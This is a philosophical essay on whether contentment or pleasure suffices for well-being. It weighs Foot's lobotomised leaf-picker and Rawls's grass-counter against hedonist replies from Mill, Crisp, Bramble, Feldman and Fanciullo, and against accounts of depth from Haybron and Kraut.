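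The reply also affects the case of the lobotomised patient. If his sister visits every afternoon and he lights up whenever she comes in, his happiness has an object that is basic in human life. If he also knows who she is and that she has come a long way to see him, it is hard to call all his happiness shallow, however he spends his mornings. Foot's example is convincing partly because she tells us only about the leaves.

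### The Wests and the Letter-Writers

Depth alone would not have solved Foot's problem with wickedness. She discusses the officials who ran the Nazi death camps, some of whom enjoyed solving administrative problems and believed they were serving a great cause. Foot thinks our temptation to say that such men could not really have been happy is only the "crooked reflection" of a truth about our concepts, and she looks for that truth in what it means to benefit someone.

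Frederick and Rosemary West were an English couple who sexually abused and murdered young women and girls. Foot told Voorhoeve that if somebody had helped them to go on without being caught, we would surely not say that this person had benefited them. Since to benefit people is to do something for their good, she infers that we have an idea of the human good that excludes the pursuit of evil. If happiness is the human good, then "happiness" in that sense must exclude evil too. She defines it as the enjoyment of good things, meaning enjoyment in pursuing and attaining right ends.

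The argument is open to doubt. We may hesitate to say that the helper "benefited" the Wests because the word sounds approving, and because their victims matter so much more. We can also resent it when wicked people get what they want, partly, it seems, because they are doing well. Foot acknowledges the old complaint that the wicked "flourish like the bay tree". A hedonist who separates well-being from morality can say that the help was good for the Wests even though it was terrible for others.

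Foot also illustrates this idea with an opposite case, the people she calls the Letter-Writers, whom the Nazis executed for opposing them. One was a farm boy from the Sudetenland, a German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. He and a companion had refused to join the SS, the Nazi force that ran the camps. He wrote to his family, "[We] would rather die than stain our consciences with such deeds of horror."

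Foot imagines that the Letter-Writers could have gone home to their families if they had given in. She says that they sacrificed their happiness in one sense but not in another, because they would not have counted what they could get by giving in as their happiness. In a sentence that Lott quotes from the book, she writes, "Happiness in life, they might have said, was not something possible for them". This answers the argument that virtue could never require the sacrifice of happiness, at least in the sense of happiness that Foot identifies with the human good.

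Foot told Lewis that someone could refuse to count as happiness what they gained by betraying their friends, even if they knew a "happy brick" would fall on their head and make them forget the betrayal, so guilt does not explain the refusal. She may be right that many people would say this. But they may be saying what they are willing to live for rather than what would be good for them. A hedonist can fully admire the farm boy and still think he gave up decades of happiness.

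### Lives that are deep but wicked, or innocent but shallow

A person can pass Foot's test of depth and fail her test of virtue, or the reverse. A camp official might adore his wife, take his children skiing, have loyal friends and be absorbed in his work. His happiness is about the things on Foot's list, so it is deep if depth depends on what happiness is about. But he fails the virtue test because he pursues evil ends. The leaf-picker passes that test because his pleasure is innocent and he harms nobody, but his happiness is shallow.

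The case of the Wests therefore doesn't show what is missing from the patient's life. Someone who rejects the argument about benefit, perhaps because they think a cruel person can be very well off, may still think that the patient is missing something important. The patient is the better case for testing whether contentment is enough for well-being, because he does nothing horrifying that could complicate our judgment.

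In "Virtues and Vices" (1978), Foot says that wisdom includes knowing what different ends are worth, for example that a life spent chasing fame at the expense of good relationships is wasted. Wisdom is a virtue, so a healthy adult who lives for something trivial has a fault of character, though a much milder one than cruelty. The lobotomised patient is different because an injury, rather than vanity or laziness, has taken away his ability to judge what matters.

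### What Foot left unfinished

To say that the patient's contentment is about something trivial, we need to know what makes things trivial. Foot admitted in "Virtues and Vices" that she had neither seen nor been able to work out a true account of this. She saw that measuring how much attention people give to things would not help, because most of us waste a good deal of our lives on unimportant ones. She thought a full account of wisdom would have to wait until someone worked out what makes things trivial.

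Foot herself had still not filled this gap more than twenty years later. When Voorhoeve interviewed her in 2002, a year after *Natural Goodness* came out, she said of the depth of a person's happiness, "I certainly don't claim to have dealt adequately with this notion". Her example was someone who thinks being fashionable is the most important thing in life. She added that we understand people who say on their deathbeds that they wasted much of their lives on things that didn't matter.

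We do understand them, but what they say is compatible with several theories. The dying woman may have discovered that fashion was never important, or she may only be judging her life by values she lacked at thirty. An own-values view can explain her regret without supposing that anything is deep or trivial apart from what people care about. The leaf-picker is harder for such a view, because he may die without regrets. If he is missing something, his present attitudes don't show it.

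Foot's list of basic things narrows the problem but does not solve it. Work is on the list, but some people work at inventing slightly different shades of lipstick. Astronomy is not obviously basic, since many people live full lives without it, yet an astronomer's happiness at a discovery can be as deep as any. If we stretch "work" to include astronomy but not the lipstick, we are already relying on an idea of what is important. Gavin Lawrence, a philosopher at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a friend of Foot's, took up her unfinished question in his essay "The Deep and the Shallow" (2018).

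### Lott on the human good as activity

We may be able to use natural goodness to explain what the patient has lost without settling what depth is. Lott argues that, for Foot, the good of any living thing consists in its characteristic activities going on properly and unimpeded. He uses an Aristotelian distinction between having a well-formed capacity and exercising it. An elephant with healthy lungs has the capacity to breathe, but at the bottom of the ocean she could not exercise it and would drown.

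On Lott's account, things can therefore go badly for a creature because it is damaged or because its surroundings stop it from acting. He gives the example of someone who refuses to cooperate with an evil regime and spends years in isolation, without friends, books or fresh air. She may be as brave and kind as before, but she can't listen to a friend or comfort a child, so her life goes worse. The lobotomised patient, by contrast, may live in a pleasant house with a large garden and an affectionate family, but the operation has damaged the abilities he would need to make much use of them.

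This explanation does not depend on whether the patient minds. What counts as an injury depends on how a species lives, and human beings live by reasoning, talking and working out what is worth doing. A kind father would refuse the operation for the same reason he would refuse to have his daughter blinded, even if somebody promised that she would never miss her sight.

Lott considers the objection that a wolf in a zoo seems to benefit from a life that isn't a wolf's life, since it gets healthy food without the danger of hunting. He answers that the food is good for the wolf because it keeps a wolf's body working, but that the wolf is still worse off for not being able to hunt. The first claim is plausible, but the second is much less obvious if the wolf is healthy, safe and not bored. Someone who doubts that the lobotomised patient is badly off will probably doubt that the wolf is, for the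 same reason.

Foot's remark about infertility also causes trouble for Lott. A man who cannot have children has a defect by her standards, but if he never wanted children and lives happily as a monk, it is hard to see how the defect makes him worse off. Some natural defects seem not to harm the person who has them, so the patient's brain damage doesn't by itself show that his life goes worse for him. Lott needs to explain why losing judgement and foresight is worse than losing a capacity one would never have used. The obvious answer is that nearly everything that matters in a human life involves judgement and foresight, but this brings back the question of what matters.

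### Were real lobotomy patients contented?

Foot's doctor may have described his patient accurately, but he was reporting how the patient seemed. The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz introduced the operation in 1935, and the American physician Walter Freeman became its best-known promoter. Freeman later favoured a version in which the instrument went in above the eye. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* says this version took less than ten minutes and required little more than an eight-inch instrument and an electric shock to knock out the patient.

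Some lobotomy patients resemble the one Foot describes. Freeman described a woman of 29 after her operation as a "smiling, lazy and satisfactory patient with the personality of an oyster". She could not remember his name and kept pouring coffee from an empty pot. Plato's Socrates used nearly the same animal as his example of pleasure without thought. Freeman called the operation's effect "surgically induced childhood", though he expected patients to mature again afterwards.

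Follow-up studies suggest that lobotomy, which the British called leucotomy, did not typically make patients cheerful. The British psychiatrist Maurice Partridge followed 300 patients and reported his findings in *Pre-frontal Leucotomy* (1950). He thought the operation worked by "reducing the complexity of psychic life". Patients became inert, less spontaneous and less responsive, and their emotions were blunted. These changes might relieve someone in torment, but we would not expect to find them in a person who enjoys every hour of the day.

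Geoffrey Tooth and Mary Newton published the largest British survey in 1961. It covered 10,365 patients who had the operation in England and Wales between 1942 and 1954. They classed 41 per cent as recovered or greatly improved and 28 per cent as slightly improved. A quarter had not changed, 2 per cent were worse and 4 per cent had died. We can learn little about contentment from these figures, because the patients had been severely ill before the operation and doctors were judging their symptoms. A man who no longer shouted or attacked the nurses could count as greatly improved whether he was happy or felt almost nothing.

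Accounts from patients and their relatives give some idea of what the categories meant in practice. Raz (2014), in *Interpreting lobotomy*, quotes a patient who wrote to ask when the doctor would perform a third lobotomy and cure a "paralyzing anxiety". The patient planned to buy a calendar and cross off the days until the operation, as prisoners do while they wait for release. This person was suffering, looked ahead and could make a grim joke about it, so was neither contented nor simple. On Science-Based Medicine, a woman remembers two lobotomised relatives from her childhood as "expressionless and indifferent to anything around them". In The Psychologist, the child of another patient rejects the claim that people often made a "superior adjustment" after the operation, saying it certainly wasn't true of their mother. These few accounts can't establish how common each outcome was, but they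 show that lobotomy did not reliably produce happiness.

Indifference is a bigger problem for the contentment theory than for hedonism. An apathetic patient gets little pleasure, so hedonism correctly implies that his well-being is low. But he may also be at ease and want nothing changed, because he hardly wants anything. If that is enough for contentment, the contentment theory implies that his well-being is as high as possible. Its defenders could add that contentment requires liking one's life at least somewhat, but they would then be relying partly on pleasure.

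To challenge hedonism, Foot needs a patient who really does delight in the leaves, all day and for years. We can stipulate this, as Thomas Nagel does when he imagines an intelligent man whom a brain injury has reduced to the condition of a contented infant. The medical record is then no objection, because the argument doesn't depend on what lobotomies did. Most loving fathers would still give their daughter the cure for the virus. But anyone who pictures the blank faces of real patients when making that judgement may be reacting to a lack of pleasure, which a hedonist would also regret. The judgement counts against hedonism only if we would still make it when picturing someone having a wonderful time.

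## How hedonists answer

Suppose the leaf-picker really is having a wonderful time, all day, for decades. Many hedonists try to show that their theory doesn't rank his life, or a life with a child's mind, above a good adult life. Others accept that ranking and try to explain why it seems wrong to us.

To compare these answers, suppose the childlike life and the adult life each last 80 years, and pleasure minus pain averages 6 in the childlike life and 5 in the adult one. Bentham's formula gives 80 × 6 = 480 for the childlike life and 80 × 5 = 400 for the adult one. A man who picked up leaves with the same delight for 80 years would also score 480.

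### Whether adults simply enjoy life more

A hedonist can object that the adult life, not the childlike one, should get the higher figure. Adults fall in love, follow symphonies and spend years mastering a trade, and someone with a child's mind can do none of this. If the adult life averages 6 over 80 years and the childlike one averages 5, their totals are 480 and 400, so hedonism supports refusing to stay a child.

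Bramble (2016) argues in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* that we underrate many of the pleasures a simple life leaves out. He discusses an example from Fred Feldman, another defender of hedonism, in which a man called Porky lives in a pigsty and for many years gets great pleasure from sex with the pigs. Porky has no human friends and knows nothing interesting, but he is never bored, lonely or ill. Bramble thinks we overestimate the size of Porky's pleasures because they are so easy to notice.

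An experience can be very pleasant without being easy to notice. Bramble borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Haybron, in which a refrigerator has whined for so long that its owner no longer notices the noise. She realises how unpleasant it was only when it stops. We may overlook pleasures in the same way. The pleasures of love, learning and art build up slowly, spread through our whole experience and depend on our thinking about the friend or the book instead of our own enjoyment. The pleasure of a massage comes on quickly in a particular part of the body, so we probably notice nearly all of it.

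This may well be right about Porky, but it helps less with the child. A girl absorbed in building a den isn't thinking about her own enjoyment either, and her love for her parents may affect how she feels all day. She could have as much unnoticed pleasure as any adult. Adults also have unnoticed displeasures, as in the refrigerator example, and a constant background worry about money could cancel much of what they gain from novels.

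These claims are about what lives are usually like, but the argument from childhood is about a hypothetical case in which the child's pleasures average 6 and the adult's 5. A hedonist who thinks the adult life would be better even in that case needs another explanation.

### Haydn and the oyster

A hedonist might reply that a child's pleasures can never be that intense. But a simple life can also contain more pleasure than a richer one if it lasts long enough. In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp (2003) asks us to imagine a soul in heaven waiting for a life on earth. An angel offers it the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, be cheerful and popular, and die at 77, or the life of an oyster, whose only pleasure is mild and bodily, like "floating very drunk in a warm bath". When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as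 the soul likes.

If Haydn's life averages 6, it scores 77 × 6 = 462. An oyster whose pleasure stays at its maximum of 0.01 matches that score after 46,200 years and then exceeds it. The same arithmetic repairs a weakness in the argument from childhood. If a child's pleasures can average at most 3 and an adult's can average 4, an adult life of 80 years can score 320, but a childlike life of 107 years can score 321.

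According to Kraut (2024), the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart (1866–1925) accepted that an oyster-like life, if long enough, would be better than a superb human life lasting a million years, and eventually a million times better. To be a million times better than even Haydn's 77-year life, an oyster's life would have to last 46.2 billion years, more than three times the present age of the universe.

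In *The Individualism of Value* (1908), McTaggart says that a conscious being can be in a valuable state without knowing that the state is valuable, and mentions the happiness of a kitten or a young child. On that view, the oyster and the leaf-picker don't have worse lives just because they couldn't explain what is good about them.

Most people find it very hard to believe that the oyster is better off than Haydn. But nobody has a clear idea of 46,200 years, let alone 46.2 billion, so a hedonist can fairly ask how far we should trust our disbelief. The oyster is also a problem for many other theories. Suppose friendship, achievement and pleasure are all good in themselves, and we simply add them together. Haydn's friendships and symphonies give him a large lead, but they stop when he dies, while the oyster's pleasure keeps accumulating. Anyone who wants to avoid McTaggart's conclusion has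 to limit how much mild pleasure can add to a life. Comparing two 80-year lives is a better test of hedonism in particular, because someone who believes in several goods can easily rank the adult life higher.

### Mill's higher pleasures

John Stuart Mill offered such a limit in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He thought it absurd to judge pleasures by quantity alone when we judge everything else by quality as well. To find out which of two pleasures is higher in quality, he would ask people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, regardless of any feeling that they morally ought to, that one is more valuable. If they wouldn't give it up for any quantity of the other, its higher quality makes quantity nearly irrelevant.

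On Mill's view, a childlike life that scores 480 isn't necessarily better than an adult life that scores 400, just as 480 pennies aren't worth more than 400 pounds. Mill's claim about "any quantity" goes further than this comparison, since enough pennies do add up to a pound. If no amount of drifting in a warm bath is worth one symphony, the oyster's life never becomes as good as Haydn's, however long it lasts.

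It is doubtful that anyone is qualified to judge between a child's pleasures and an adult's. An adult whose memories of early childhood have faded can't refresh them by getting into a sandpit, because she will be thinking about the time or how she looks. To feel what a four-year-old feels, she would have to lose the understanding she needs to compare the two lives.

The leaf-picker has a better claim to have lived both lives, if he was an ordinary adult before his operation. Asked which he prefers, he might well choose the leaves. Mill's answer is that people who give themselves up entirely to lower pleasures have already lost the capacity for higher ones. The leaf-picker plainly has lost it, so it's reasonable not to treat his preference as decisive. But the healthy adult is no better placed, because she can't enjoy leaves as he does. If we disqualify him for what he can no longer enjoy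 and accept her despite what she can't enjoy, we assume in advance that her life is better.

People's ordinary choices don't fit Mill's test very well either. Someone who loves both poetry and swimming will often put down the poems and go for a swim. But she would refuse to give up the ability to read poetry. This suggests that she values the ability, or the kind of life it makes possible, not that every hour of poetry is a better pleasure than every hour of swimming.

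Crisp sets out a dilemma that critics have long put to Mill. If higher pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, the difference is only one of quantity. If they are better for some other reason, such as being nobler, then nobility is a second good alongside pleasure. In an earlier discussion, Crisp suggested on Mill's behalf that nobility might make an experience more pleasant. Even then he didn't find this entirely satisfactory, because if nobility can increase the value of a pleasure, it's hard to see why it couldn't be good for us without any pleasure.

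Crisp later answers by looking more closely at what people say about their own enjoyment. In his example, a woman drinks a small glass of cool lemonade on a hot day. She prefers it to tepid water because it is cool and sweet, which is a judgement of quality. She would prefer a large, ice-cold glass because the pleasure would be stronger and last longer. She has also just read *Pride and Prejudice*, and she says that no amount of lemonade could give her as much enjoyment as the novel did, because of its wit, syntax and characters. On Crisp's account, these qualities explain why she enjoys the book so much more, but only the enjoyment makes reading it good for her.

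This avoids a second good, but it ties the ranking to what a particular person enjoys. Crisp sees the consequence. He imagines that the angel offers to alter the soul's desires as well, so that it would want the oyster's pleasures far more strongly than Haydn's. In this paper, Crisp holds that an experience is enjoyable because the person having it wants it for the way it feels. Stronger desire therefore means more enjoyment, and he concludes that a hedonist must "bite the bullet" and accept that the oyster's life would then be better. (He later defended the different view that pleasure is a felt quality, in *Reasons and the Good*. The angel would then have to make the oyster's experiences feel better, and could simply do so.)

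The childlike life is much closer to the altered oyster's life than to the original oyster's. Someone with a child's mind wants most of all to finish her sandcastle, and *Pride and Prejudice* would bore her. Crisp's solution explains why an adult with adult tastes gets more from Haydn's life than from an oyster's, but it gives no reason to think that the child-minded person is missing anything.

### Bramble on repeated pleasures

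Bramble's second explanation of what is wrong with Porky's life doesn't depend on how pleasant that life is. He claims that a pleasure that feels no different from earlier ones adds nothing in itself to how well a person's whole life goes. Bodily pleasures soon become repetitive, but the pleasures of love, learning and art keep changing, because no two friends are alike and a good film is unlike any other.

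Suppose pleasures of a new kind fill only 20 of the 80 years in the childlike life, but 60 in the adult one. If only those years count, the childlike life, at 6 points a year, scores 6 × 20 = 120, and the adult life, at 5 points a year, scores 5 × 60 = 300. A longer life doesn't raise the oyster's score either, because its later days are much like its first.

Heathwood objected that Porky could vary his life with new farms, new scenery, other animals and drugs. Bramble replies that these would mostly be new ways of getting the same pleasures, because Porky doesn't love any pig for what makes it different, doesn't care about the view and doesn't learn anything. Another objection is that Mary's morning coffee does her some good even if it tastes the same every day. Bramble answers that many apparent repeats contain something new, such as a new café or a different conversation, and that those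 that don't can still be useful because they refresh us and keep us going until something new comes along.

The theory fits the leaf-picker well, if each day is just like the last. He may have forgotten yesterday's leaves, but on this theory a pleasure must be new in his life, not just seem new to him. The child is a harder case, because childhood is full of first times, and Bramble himself lists learning to ride a bicycle among his examples of varied pleasures. She might run out of first times over eighty years with a mind that never develops. But a child, unlike Porky, loves her friends for what makes each of them different, so she could keep having new pleasures as long as she kept meeting people.

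Some hedonists will say that Bramble has abandoned their theory by counting something besides how pleasant a pleasure is. He disagrees, because he defines hedonism as the view that two beings with exactly the same pleasures and pains must be equally well off. His theory fits this definition, since two people with the same pleasures can't differ in how varied those pleasures are. He also keeps what he considers the best reason for being a hedonist, which is that nothing can benefit us without affecting our experience.

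Bramble's theory has stranger consequences in other cases. If the leaf-picker caught pneumonia at 40 and a doctor saved him, giving him thirty more years of the same delight, the theory implies that those years would not in themselves make his life better for him. They wouldn't be useful either, because he would have no new pleasures to wait for. The theory therefore implies that the doctor did him no good, which few people who had watched him enjoying the garden would believe.

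Pain makes the difficulty worse. Someone who has the same migraine every month for thirty years is surely worse off than someone who has it once. But if repeated pains count and repeated pleasures don't, a leaf-picker with a monthly migraine has a life that gets worse every month, however happy he is between attacks. A hedonist could avoid this by letting repeated pleasures count for less instead of nothing. But then enough of them might add up to a great deal, and the oyster would be a problem again.

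### Feldman on what a pleasure is about

Feldman revises hedonism by treating the pleasure that matters as an attitude, that of being pleased about something. A man may be pleased that his daughter has passed her exam, or pleased to feel warm water on his back. Since the attitude always has an object, hedonists can weigh a pleasure by whether its object is real, how much the object deserves to please anyone, or how high the object ranks (music might rank above mud, for example).

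If childish pleasures count for half because their objects are on a low level, the childlike life scores 480 × ½ = 240, well below the adult's 400. Any weight below five-sixths puts the adult ahead. Feldman can use weights without misrepresenting his own view, because on his theory an hour without pleasure adds nothing. They would misrepresent Aristotle's view, since he thought we would want to see and understand even without pleasure.

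The adjustment for truth makes little difference in these cases because the child's sandcastle and the patient's leaves are real, although a child who is pleased that Father Christmas has come is pleased about something false. The adjustments for worth and level can distinguish between the lives only if we know that leaves deserve less pleasure than novels, and poets and botanists have taken great pleasure in leaves. Feldman's theory therefore needs an account of triviality, which Foot admitted she didn't have.

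A fixed discount also only delays the result. At half weight, the childlike life gains 3 a year, so it passes 400 in its 134th year.

Whether the adjusted theory is still hedonism depends on what determines the weights. In the handbook chapter *Hedonism*, Gregory (2015) gives the example of a man who is pleased to own a Ferrari. If the value of his pleasure depends on the value of Ferraris, two people could have exactly the same experiences and differ in well-being. Gregory compares this to an office where the phone is the only source of noise, but the amount of noise depends on how many people have the number. Similarly, experience could be the only source of well-being even though other things affect how much each experience contributes.

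Gregory thinks this is coherent but doubts that it keeps hedonism's appeal, part of which was that we can't become better or worse off without noticing. If the value of Ferraris matters, the man may have no idea how well his life is going. The adjusted theory also comes very close to the hybrid view, on which a person's good is enjoying things that are worth enjoying. If worthless objects get a weight of zero, the two views hardly differ.

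Fanciullo (2020), in *Reviving Hedonism*, reads Feldman as thinking that the object of a pleasure makes no difference to how much it benefits us, so Feldman's adjustments may be better seen as options for other hedonists than as his own theory. Fanciullo tries out a version in which the object does matter. In this version, a pleasure benefits us more if anyone capable of wanting its object has stronger reasons to want that object. He then worries that he has designed the theory just to give the answers people expect. If enjoyment is the only basic good, differences in well-being ought to depend only on differences in enjoyment.

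### Accepting that the contented patient does well

A hedonist can avoid all these adjustments by accepting that the leaf-picker is doing better than most of us, but must then explain why hardly anyone believes it. Bramble reports that Heathwood offers such an explanation for Porky, whose life lacks dignity, virtue and achievement. Heathwood suggests that we confuse these with well-being, and we could be making the same mistake about the leaf-picker.

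Crisp adds that how impressive a mind seems depends on what we compare it with. We are proud of Einstein's understanding, but it is nothing compared with omniscience, and a mouse might excel by mouse standards as much as Mozart did by ours. An adult who looks down on a child's mind should perhaps remember that a god could look down on hers in the same way. Crisp thinks enjoyment is much less vulnerable to such comparisons, because an hour of fun is worth having whatever anyone else can do.

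This comparison may make adults more modest about their achievements, but it doesn't show that understanding is worthless, since a small amount of something good is still good. It could also be used against pleasure, because human enjoyment might look feeble to a being capable of far greater bliss. And a father choosing for his daughter is comparing two lives she could have, not comparing her with a god.

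Crisp also describes a woman who writes a great novel, has the virtues and makes scientific discoveries, but takes no pleasure in any of it. He doubts that such a life is of any value to her. Many people will agree, which is a problem for anyone who thinks achievement benefits us whether or not we enjoy it. But someone who thinks we need both enjoyment and something worth enjoying would say the same about her, so her case gives us no reason to think the delighted leaf-picker lacks nothing.

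Gregory finds it hard to accept the hedonist's ranking for people with severe cognitive disorders. He agrees that there are practical reasons to want fewer such disorders. But he hopes that his own child won't have one partly for the child's sake, not only because of how the child would feel or how other people would be affected. Heathwood's explanation doesn't easily account for this hope, because a parent can distinguish achievement from well-being and still think the child would be worse off. The hope is weaker evidence against hedonism if Gregory is also picturing frustration or loneliness, which often accompany such disorders and which a hedonist would count against the child's well-being.

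### Fanciullo's reliabilist hedonism

Fanciullo offers a more ambitious explanation of our unease. He keeps the simple claim that only enjoyable experiences are basically good for us, in proportion to their intensity and duration. He adds that when something seems good for a person, our judgement tracks how reliably that kind of thing has led to enjoyment in our own experience, which is why the view is called "reliabilist hedonism".

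His account of how this happens has three parts:

- An enjoyable experience is one in which we see ourselves as getting something we genuinely desire, meaning something that attracts or excites us and not merely something we are disposed to go after.
- Desires that lead to enjoyment become stronger, and desires that lead to unpleasantness become weaker. Over time we come to want things such as friendship for their own sake, because people who care only about the enjoyment don't make real friends.
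- Our judgements about what is good for people reflect these desires.

Fanciullo compares the result to a case in which your friend Ann has let you down many times. You need to get to hospital, and he stipulates that this time Ann will certainly take you. You know you can count on her, but you still feel uneasy about saying so. Years of disappointment have taught you not to rely on her, and the unease persists even when you know that this rule doesn't apply.

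Hedonists can explain the father's refusal in the same way. Memory, foresight and understanding have helped him to enjoy nearly everything he has enjoyed, and people who lose them usually suffer. His alarm continues even when we stipulate that his daughter will be delighted for eighty years, though the stipulation removes the reason for it. The same explanation would apply to an adult who recoils from a childlike life.

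Eden Lin, a critic of hedonism, objected to an earlier explanation of this kind by Matthew Silverstein. Lin argues that if conditioning gives us no reason to trust the desires behind our other judgements about what is good, it gives us no reason to trust our judgement that pleasure is good either. He adds that if our desires had developed to spread our genes, we wouldn't conclude that spreading our genes was the only good. Fanciullo answers that enjoyment consists partly in seeing ourselves as getting what we desire, so it is no coincidence that our desires point towards enjoyment, and therefore towards our good if enjoyment is our good.

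That last step assumes hedonism. Fanciullo accepts that the way our desires develop doesn't by itself count for or against the theory. So his account shows how hedonism could be true even though so many people judge otherwise, but it gives doubters no reason to believe it. A critic can say that we learned to value understanding because it is good for us, and that we enjoy it for the same reason.

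Fanciullo also accepts some hard cases. In one, Bea enjoys only hurting and killing people after a disturbing childhood. Fanciullo thinks that if her desires never change and she never faces any consequences, hurting people may benefit her as much as loving our partners benefits us. Anyone who accepts this should have little trouble accepting that an innocent leaf-picker does well.

One of Fanciullo's own examples makes our reaction to the leaf-picker harder to explain. He discusses a woman who loves durian, a fruit he expects most readers to find putrid. If we judged only from our own experience, we would think that eating it was bad for her. We change our minds once we learn that she enjoys it, because we are then judging whether it is good for her to eat something she enjoys. But we also know that the leaf-picker enjoys his leaves. If knowing about her enjoyment is enough to settle the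 matter in her case, knowing about his should settle it in his, yet most fathers would still give their daughter the cure.

Fanciullo could reply that understanding has helped us in far more situations than any fruit has, so our alarm at losing it is much harder to suppress. This claim about how people learn predicts that the alarm would be weaker in people whose understanding had brought them mostly grief.

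## What depth could be and whether well-being needs it

If our alarm at the leaf-picker's life is more than an old habit, he must lack something that pleasure doesn't supply. "Depth" is one name for it, but philosophers mean different things by such words. Some mean how much a feeling affects the rest of a person's mind. Others mean the richness of an experience, the abilities an activity uses, or the worth of what a person enjoys.

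A third case, alongside the happy child and the lobotomised patient, helps to compare these ideas. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The man is intelligent and makes his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. He is an uninjured adult, and we can suppose he is perfectly content.

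### Feelings that affect the whole mind

The pleasure of eating a cracker soon passes and changes little in us, whereas a serene or irritable mood affects how we react to whatever happens next. Haybron (2022), in *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect*, calls passing pleasures "peripheral" and moods and emotions "central". He argues that central states make up most of happiness, by which he means a state of mind and not well-being. A review of his earlier book, *The Pursuit of Unhappiness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists four marks of central states: they are productive (they dispose us to have other feelings like them), persistent, pervasive and profound. Intensity isn't on the list, because sex can be intensely pleasant and still leave a person emotionally unmoved.

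Haybron explains the difference with a robot that guards a warehouse. When the robot finds a cockroach, it deals with the insect and carries on. When it detects a burglar, it goes on high alert, treats every small anomaly as a threat and stays that way for some time after the police have left. After many recent break-ins, it also goes on alert more easily, even on a quiet night. The cockroach response corresponds to a passing pleasure or annoyance, the high alert to a mood or emotion, and the lower threshold to what Haybron calls a mood propensity.

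Haybron counts mood propensities as part of happiness, so he thinks someone can feel good without being very happy. In his example, a mourner laughs heartily at a funeral, but his good cheer could give way to grief at any moment. Scott Hill replies that we think the mourner unhappy only because we assume he is sad underneath. Haybron answers that we can imagine the laughter as entirely genuine and still think that something is wrong. Rossi (2018) agrees with Hill about mood propensities and would also count sensory pleasures as part of happiness.

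Haybron thinks hedonists about happiness make a category mistake when they measure it by adding up pleasant moments. Pleasures are events, like a car engine knocking, while happiness is a condition, like a car being in good repair.

A child who wakes up cheerful, trusts the people around her and soon recovers from a fall has a happiness that is deep in this sense, even if her moods change quickly. So does the grass-counter, if counting keeps him serene all day rather than giving him a brief, superficial pleasure with each blade, like that of eating a cracker. The delighted leaf-picker's happiness is the deepest of the three. His high spirits last, affect everything he does and are very hard to disturb, whereas a healthy adult can lose hers over a letter from the bank. Affective depth explains what was wrong with the many real lobotomy patients whose emotions were blunted, but Foot's argument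 needs a patient who is delighted, and affective depth can't explain what is missing from his life.

Haybron thinks well-being consists partly in "authentic" happiness, which fulfils a person's emotional nature. In his example, Henry farms because he considers it noble, though he would be happier running a model railway shop. Haybron thinks Henry would be better off with the shop, regardless of which he values more.

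It is hard to know what this implies for the leaf-picker. Picking leaves fulfils the emotional nature he has now but not the one he had before the operation, and if the earlier one is the standard, we need to know why. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Haybron also says that a person must function properly and have the richness of an ordinary human life. This would exclude the leaf-picker, but the review objects that it depends on an idea of a normal, healthy human being, which Haybron had hoped to do without.

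### Richness of experience

Richard Kraut tries to explain richness without appealing to anything outside a person's mind. In *The Quality of Life* (2018), he departs from the Aristotelian view he used to defend and argues that only conscious experience directly makes a life better or worse. Theunissen (2023), in *Activity, Consciousness and Well-Being*, examines this position, which Kraut calls strong experientialism. It implies, as hedonism does, that two people with identical experiences are equally well off, even if one of them is under an illusion. But the quality of an experience is more than its pleasantness. An hour spent following an argument may be better for someone than an equally pleasant hour in a warm bath, because more is going on in the experience of following the argument.

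Kraut counts activity as part of experience. To listen to a piece of music properly, we have to follow the phrases, connect them and respond to them. He argues that someone who has the experience of thinking a thought is thereby thinking it, so a person listening to music in Nozick's experience machine could be as active as anyone in a concert hall.

This explains the leaf-picker's case well. A leaf may please him as much as a symphony pleases someone else, but his experience of it includes no comparison with last autumn, no curiosity about the tree and no thought of what he will do when the lawn is clear. The child understands little too, but her first sight of snow may be more vivid than anything her parents feel that year. We can't tell how well the grass-counter is doing until we know what he is thinking. If he looks for patterns and makes conjectures about how grass grows, he may have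 a richer life than many people with more conventional hobbies.

Theunissen's main objection is that we can seem to understand something without understanding it. A listener may be absorbed and exhilarated by a piece of music while misunderstanding how its parts fit together. If her experience feels exactly like real understanding, Kraut has to say that she is doing as well as a listener who does understand, although only the second listener has succeeded in what she was trying to do. If it feels different, the experience machine can't guarantee anyone the experience of understanding, because a listener who is really thinking can always make a mistake.

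We can adapt the objection to the leaf-picker. Suppose he comes to believe that each leaf carries a coded message from an angel, and he spends his days ingeniously deciphering the messages. His experience is now intricate and exciting, but almost everything he thinks is false. Kraut's view seems to imply that the delusion has improved his life considerably. Some people will accept this, but a father who wanted depth for his daughter would hardly be satisfied if she had a life like this.

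Theunissen also compares two novelists who compose the same great novel, one in the real world and one in the machine. Even if nobody reads the real novel, someone could find it in a library, so she thinks it has a value that the imaginary one lacks. But Kraut denies that the two novelists differ in well-being, and a difference in the value of their books doesn't show that they do.

Rich experiences can also be terrible. A night under bombardment may be more vivid and complex than a month of ordinary evenings, but that alone makes nobody better off. Anyone who counts richness as part of well-being therefore has to explain how it combines with pleasure and pain.

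### The exercise of capacities

For perfectionists, an activity is deep if it makes full use of human abilities such as reasoning, imagination and sympathy. The leaf-picker has lost many of these abilities. The grass-counter has first-rate abilities but doesn't use them in the activity he cares about. A child building a den may be using nearly every ability she has, but these are only a small part of what an adult can do, so whether building the den is deep depends on whether we judge it by her abilities or an adult's.

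Rawls's related Aristotelian Principle is that, other things being equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more as the abilities develop and the activities become more complex. For example, someone who can play both draughts and chess will usually prefer chess. This is a claim about what people enjoy, so a hedonist can accept it and conclude that complex activities are better for us only because we enjoy them more. Rawls himself says that if the grass-counter can't enjoy anything else, and nobody can feasibly change him, a life built around counting is good for him.

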